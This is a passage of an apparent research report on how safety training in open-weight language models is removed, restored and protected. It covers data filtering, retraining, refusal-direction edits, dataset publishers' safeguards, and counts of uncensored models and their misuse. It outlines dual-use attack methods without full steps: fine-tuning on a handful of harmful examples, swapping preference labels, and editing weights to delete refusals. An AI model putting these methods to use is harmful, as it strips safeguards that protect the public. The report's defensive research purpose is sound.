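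Shilov and others (2025) pre-train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a designated part of its parameters, which the developer can then delete. As with filtering, the aim is for the remaining weights never to hold that knowledge.

If dangerous biology has been filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Ten harmful examples can teach an ordinary chat model to give information it already has, but they can't teach a filtered model the biology it lacks. Reversed safety data would have the same limitation, since the released collections contain little expert knowledge. A filtered model could still lose its refusals as easily as any other, but its answers would be less competent.

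An attacker could supply the missing information by training the model on scientific papers or by including it in the prompt. O'Brien and others found that filtered models could use information given in the prompt. Filtering also does little about hate speech, harassment or simple fraud, which need no specialist knowledge. It is most useful against a narrow set of severe harms, and developers can apply it only to models they have not yet pre-trained.

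### Retraining a model for safety

A company that worries that a model from an unknown source may have had its safety training removed can train its own copy on safety data again. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 from their comparison of six removal methods. They retrained each version with the same six methods, using either 950 preference pairs from the Peking University group's safety data or 500 from HH-RLHF.

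DPO was one of the weakest methods for removing safety training but, in most cases, the strongest for restoring it. It restored safety only partially, though, and was not the strongest method on Llama models that had lost their safety training through LoRA or its memory-saving variant, QLoRA. It also reduced Llama's general ability more than the other methods did, while Gemma's hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the data. Their removal set pairs clear compliance with stock refusals, and the compliant answers are easy to imitate. In the released safety data, the chosen answer is often just the less harmful of two, and a model that imitates it may copy the wording without learning the preference. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not explain why DPO worked on Llama models stripped of safety training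 with ORPO but not on those stripped with LoRA, when both groups were about equally unsafe.

The Peking University data restored more safety than HH-RLHF. With HH-RLHF, the four imitation methods lowered unsafety by at most 0.20 on Llama models that had lost their safety training through LoRA, QLoRA or another adapter method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Peking University set being nearly twice as large and covering 19 categories of harm instead of 10. Label quality may also matter, since few of the answers HH-RLHF marks as harmless are refusals.

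Retraining can do damage when a model doesn't need it. Most removal methods had barely affected Gemma 2, and retraining those nearly intact versions with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers would have this effect if many of them were worse than the answers Gemma already gave. A company that retrains every outside model as a precaution could therefore make the ones that were already safe less safe.

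To simulate several parties retraining a model in turn, as may happen in practice, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their five-round ORPO test on Llama 3.1 with released data for the repairs. With the Peking University data, each repair worked, but repairs and removals again grew weaker over the rounds, and the model's general ability declined modestly. With HH-RLHF, the first repair lowered the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. In later rounds the score settled at about 0.77, and neither repairs nor removals changed it much.

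### Restoring refusals without retraining

A company that fine-tuned a model itself usually still has the original, which makes a cheaper repair possible. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, published a method that copies a refusal signal from the original into the fine-tuned version. They calculate the signal, r, by subtracting the original model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then edit selected weights so that a layer's output h becomes

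h + α (r · Πh) r

Π keeps only the part of h that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. That part should be large when a request is harmful, so the edit pushes the model towards refusal, and the push should be close to zero when the request is harmless.

The researchers tested the method on versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B and Gemma 2 9B that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows attack success rates before and after the edit for plain harmful requests, harmful requests in the model's field, and requests with added text that a program had optimized to defeat refusals.

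| Model | Plain requests | Requests in its field | Optimized requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

False refusals of harmless requests changed by about one percentage point or less, and ability scores changed only slightly, except that the Gemma finance model dropped by up to five points on one test. The gains were uneven, and for the Llama finance model the improvement on requests in its field was two requests out of 142.

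Four of the five models refused nearly all plain harmful requests before the edit, so they had lost little of their safety training. None had undergone harmful fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues trace the weakened refusal signal to earlier layers, and more severe damage might disrupt those layers further. The repair also needs the original chat model, because the fine-tuned model's own refusal signal worked less well in their tests.

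Anyone with a model's weights can add or remove a refusal direction. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make removal harder by switching off the neurons most responsible for refusal, a few at a time, while preference training teaches the rest of the network to refuse. The resulting models were much more resistant to edits that target a few neurons or a single direction. The study excluded fine-tuning attacks, so it is unknown whether spreading refusal through the network would also protect it against fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples.

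## What dataset publishers and users of open models have done

Publishers of safety data can try to prevent its misuse by restricting how others use it or by leaving part of it out. Several foresaw that someone could train harmful models on their data, but the early ones released the harmful answers anyway and asked people not to misuse them. Thousands of models without working refusals are now available online, but many of their makers used methods that need no harmful answers.

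### Anthropic's reasons for releasing its red-team data

Anthropic put its red-team conversations on GitHub in August 2022. In an appendix to their paper, Ganguli and colleagues listed arguments for and against the release. They wanted to encourage a norm of sharing red-teaming findings, and thought other researchers could use the data to build safety classifiers and automate red-teaming. They also cited the cost of collecting such data and an earlier public collection of about 5,000 adversarial conversations, which seemed widely used and useful.

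The first argument against release was that "you can use the data to explicitly train harmful agents." The others were that critics might publicize the worst examples, readers might find the material upsetting, some personal information might remain, and the conversations might expose weaknesses in deployed systems.

The appendix gives no estimate of how much the data would help an attacker, and in 2022 there was little evidence on the question. The experiments with 10 to 100 harmful examples came a year later. They strengthen the case for release, because an attacker needs very few examples compared with the thousands of conversations a researcher needs to map the kinds of attack people try.

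The paper also includes a datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about how a dataset was made and what it is for. In answer to a question about tasks the data should not be used for, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it could train models to give more harmful responses and "should not be used for that purpose." They withheld the classifier that had scored the conversations for harmlessness and removed text that looked like personal information. But anyone could download the conversations, so the warning depended on users choosing to follow it.

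### Licences and data-use agreements

In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues acknowledged that someone could in theory use the dataset to train a malicious assistant, and they condemned such use. They chose a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source.

This licence is poorly suited to preventing reversal. A hobbyist who trains a model on the unsafe answers and gives it away may not be breaking the non-commercial condition, whereas a company that uses the data to make its product safer could be. People who build harmful services also ignore licences. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined web applications that ran on models without effective safeguards. The applications relied on 98 open models, and their operators were breaking the licence terms of at least a quarter of them. Those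 licences covered models, but there is no obvious reason why the same operators would respect a data licence.

Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) explicitly discussed label reversal in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*. Their method starts with harmful text that people have already written, such as hate speech and social media posts about illegal activity. A model writes a request that the text could plausibly answer. The safe answer either comes from GPT-4 or is a stock apology. The method produced 10,254 preference pairs covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activities.

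These pairs are much cleaner than those in HH-RLHF. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that the preferred answer was appropriate in 99% and the rejected one was inappropriate in all of them. Swapping the labels would therefore nearly always favour harmful text over a safe answer. However, much of the harmful text is comments and posts, so a model trained on it might learn to write abuse rather than give detailed help.

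Shi and colleagues noted that someone could invert the labels to train a harmful model, but said this was "not a particularly new risk" because other paired data, such as sentences rewritten from one sentiment to another, could produce a similar outcome. They were right about the mechanism, since a model can be trained in either direction on any set of opposed answers. But the comparison barely addresses the severity of the harm, because a model trained on reversed film reviews would only write more negative reviews. A better argument would have been that most of the harmful text was already public.

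They planned to require anyone who wanted the data to sign an agreement encouraging only ethical use. This would let them see who was asking and might discourage a casual attacker. It would not control what people did with their copies, and someone planning to misuse the data could still sign.

### Withholding code or harmful answers

Yi and colleagues, who tested reversed DPO on Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, withheld their code, as an internal review required. Researchers can request access by explaining how they plan to use it. Withholding the code probably makes little difference to attackers, because ordinary training software supports the methods, though it may stop people who would run a finished program but would not assemble one.

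Two datasets from 2026 leave out the harmful answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) provides 805 prompts for testing whether a model adjusts its help to the user's apparent intent. The prompts form 115 sets, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. The researchers released the prompts, labels, grading criteria and code, but withheld the models' unsafe answers.

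This dataset has no labels to swap and no harmful answers to imitate. An attacker could still use its 115 malicious prompts, about as many questions as the 2023 experiments needed. The answers would have to come from elsewhere, and current models would supply some of them. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five wordings of each ambiguous request, and on average the models answered at least one wording unsafely for 47% of the requests. The initial prompts also came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which already includes answers.

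Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) published 2,400 training examples in November as part of *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. Half are harmful requests with safe answers, and half are harmless requests that look dangerous. They acknowledge that the harmful requests could be misused, but argue that the dataset's small size limits large-scale misuse and that the harmful requests come from data already public. The first argument is weak, since 1,200 harmful requests are far more than an attacker needs. The second is stronger, because withholding copies of public requests would protect very little.

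Their results also suggest that a dataset without harmful answers can be just as useful for safety training. They took a Llama 3.1 model with no previous safety training and trained one copy on their 2,400 examples and another on a public set of 262,000. The copy trained on the smaller set gave fewer unsafe answers on average (4.4% against 10.8%) and refused unnecessarily at about the same rate. But both copies were trained with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training needs a rejected answer for each request, and a classifier that recognizes harmful answers needs examples of them, so a publisher who leaves out harmful answers gives up some defensive uses of the data.

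The table compares these choices for a dataset of preference pairs.

| Publisher's choice | Can an attacker swap labels or imitate harmful answers? | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people not to train harmful models | Yes | Nothing more |
| Use a non-commercial licence | Yes | Nothing more |
| Require a signed agreement | Yes, after obtaining a copy | Access to the data |
| Withhold the attack code | Yes | Ordinary training software |
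| Release questions and safe answers | No | Harmful answers |
| Release questions only | No | Harmful answers, and refusals for preference training |

Only the last two choices change what an attacker can do with the published files. Even these would probably hinder an attacker very little, unless the missing answers contained expert knowledge. Later restrictions also can't remove copies of BeaverTails or the Anthropic data that people have already downloaded.

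### How many models have lost their safety training

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers models published there between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched for terms that people use to advertise uncensored models and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results.

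The search found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. Another 8,164 entries were compressed copies of such models, which run on ordinary computers, and 547 were merges of several models. No one checked the classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The search missed private models, models on other sites, and models that their makers did not advertise in recognizable terms.

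Lin and colleagues arrived at a much larger number, 11,598, using data from July 2025. They mapped which models and datasets came from which others, then trained a classifier to infer from these links whether a model had safeguards. To check the results, they gave a sample of models 55 harmful requests. The 84 models classified as lacking safeguards answered an average of 69% of the requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the 22 classified as having them.

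Their count includes copies, merges and models that never had safety training, as well as models that had it removed. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is the original pre-trained Mistral 7B, which many people use as a starting point for harmless projects. Total downloads for the list are therefore a poor measure of demand for models with safety training removed.

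In a third count, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs. The three counts overlap and use different definitions, so they can't be added together. 10a Labs' figure of 3,471 is the best estimate of how many separate times someone removed a model's safety training and shared the result, though it leaves out everything before 2024.

Removing a model from Hugging Face may not remove its copies. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of these accounts has since disappeared from the site, along with its 936 copies. The company argues that removed models survive in copies elsewhere, but does not say how many of these 936 did. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

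### Fine-tuning and weight editing

People remove safety training either by fine-tuning a model or by editing its weights to suppress refusal. The balance has shifted towards editing since November 2025, after the release of a free tool that automates it. Editing previously required some knowledge of a model's internal workings, but with the tool it takes one command.

The number of new original models rose from about 89 per month before the tool's release to about 338 per month afterwards. The tool produced 54% of new original models in early 2026. Its users were also more likely to publish again. About 49% published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods.

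10a Labs gives no overall split between the two approaches, but its figures allow a rough estimate. About 1,520 originals appeared in the four and a half months after the tool's release, at 338 a month. If the tool made 54% of them throughout that period, it made about 820, or 24% of all 3,471 originals. A further 17% came from weight editing with no identifiable tool, so weight editing accounts for at least about 41%.

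Another 21% of the originals have no information about how people made them. The remaining 38% or so includes fine-tuned models and some made with older editing software. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for at most about 59% of the total, a figure that assumes it produced every model whose method is unknown. In early 2026 its share was at most 46%.

Released safety data may matter less for removing safety training, because finding a refusal direction requires only lists of harmful and harmless questions, without harmful answers or preference labels.

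### What data the makers used

For models made by training, Lin and colleagues examined the datasets that makers listed on the models' pages. They identified 398 toxic datasets, which contain harmful material, and 161 from which someone had removed refusals and other answers shaped by ethical norms. The classifier they used was less accurate for datasets than for models, with a precision of 92.5% in tests, so the exact numbers are uncertain. 10a Labs used a different search and definition and counted 178 malicious datasets.

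A toxic dataset whose name refers to DPO was listed for one model in Lin and colleagues' study. This suggests that people outside research have tried using preference training to make models give harmful answers. They may not have swapped the labels in a released safety dataset to do this, since a dataset made for the purpose would already have the harmful answer marked as chosen.

Deleting refusals from training data is a different technique from reversing preference data, and people who share models were already using it in 2023. Many open instruction datasets contain answers from ChatGPT, including some refusals, and a pre-trained model trained on these answers learns to refuse too. Deleting the refusals and moralizing answers before training lets the model learn to follow instructions without learning when to decline.

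This method needs no harmful answers or safety dataset, and it reverses nothing if the starting model never had safety training. It can work well, judging by Chehbouni and colleagues' models, which almost never refused after training on only the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The effect on a finished chat model would be less predictable, as the experiments on ordinary instruction data showed.

Released safety data would be most likely to turn up in the toxic datasets. These might contain unsafe answers from BeaverTails, text from a language model, or both, and counting the datasets does not show which. Researchers could compare their text with the main released collections and report how much matches. A high match would show that makers use the released data, but not that they would have failed without it. If the comparison also caught reworded text, a low match would be stronger evidence that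 the released data matters little.

### Evidence of misuse

Some people clearly want these models for harmful purposes. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended a model with safety removed, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous. The largest group, 37% of all applications, were general chatbots, and another 16% were tools for processing documents. A language model made these judgements too, so the 25% is approximate.

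New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase did not follow the growth in models, and it began before the automated editing tool appeared. 10a Labs attributes it to software that made open models easier to install and run. If so, use depends more on how easy the models are to run than on how many are available, and adding or removing one training dataset would have little effect.

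Companies also use these models. One business commissioned a model from a well-known maker and sells access to it. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web-based AI applications and found that 52 ran on models without effective safeguards. The services included erotic role-play, some of it involving children, and help with hacking. They also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

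This evidence comes from public pages and forum posts, not police investigations or victim reports. It shows that people build and advertise harmful services, but not how many crimes those services made possible or whether the criminals would have succeeded with other tools. It also leaves out anyone who removes a model's safety training and uses the modified model privately. Yi and colleagues point out that even a hidden watermark in a model's output could help trace only public misuse.

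Lin and colleagues cite reports that two malicious chatbots sold on underground forums ran on GPT-J. This early open model never had safety training, so there was none to remove with reversed safety data.
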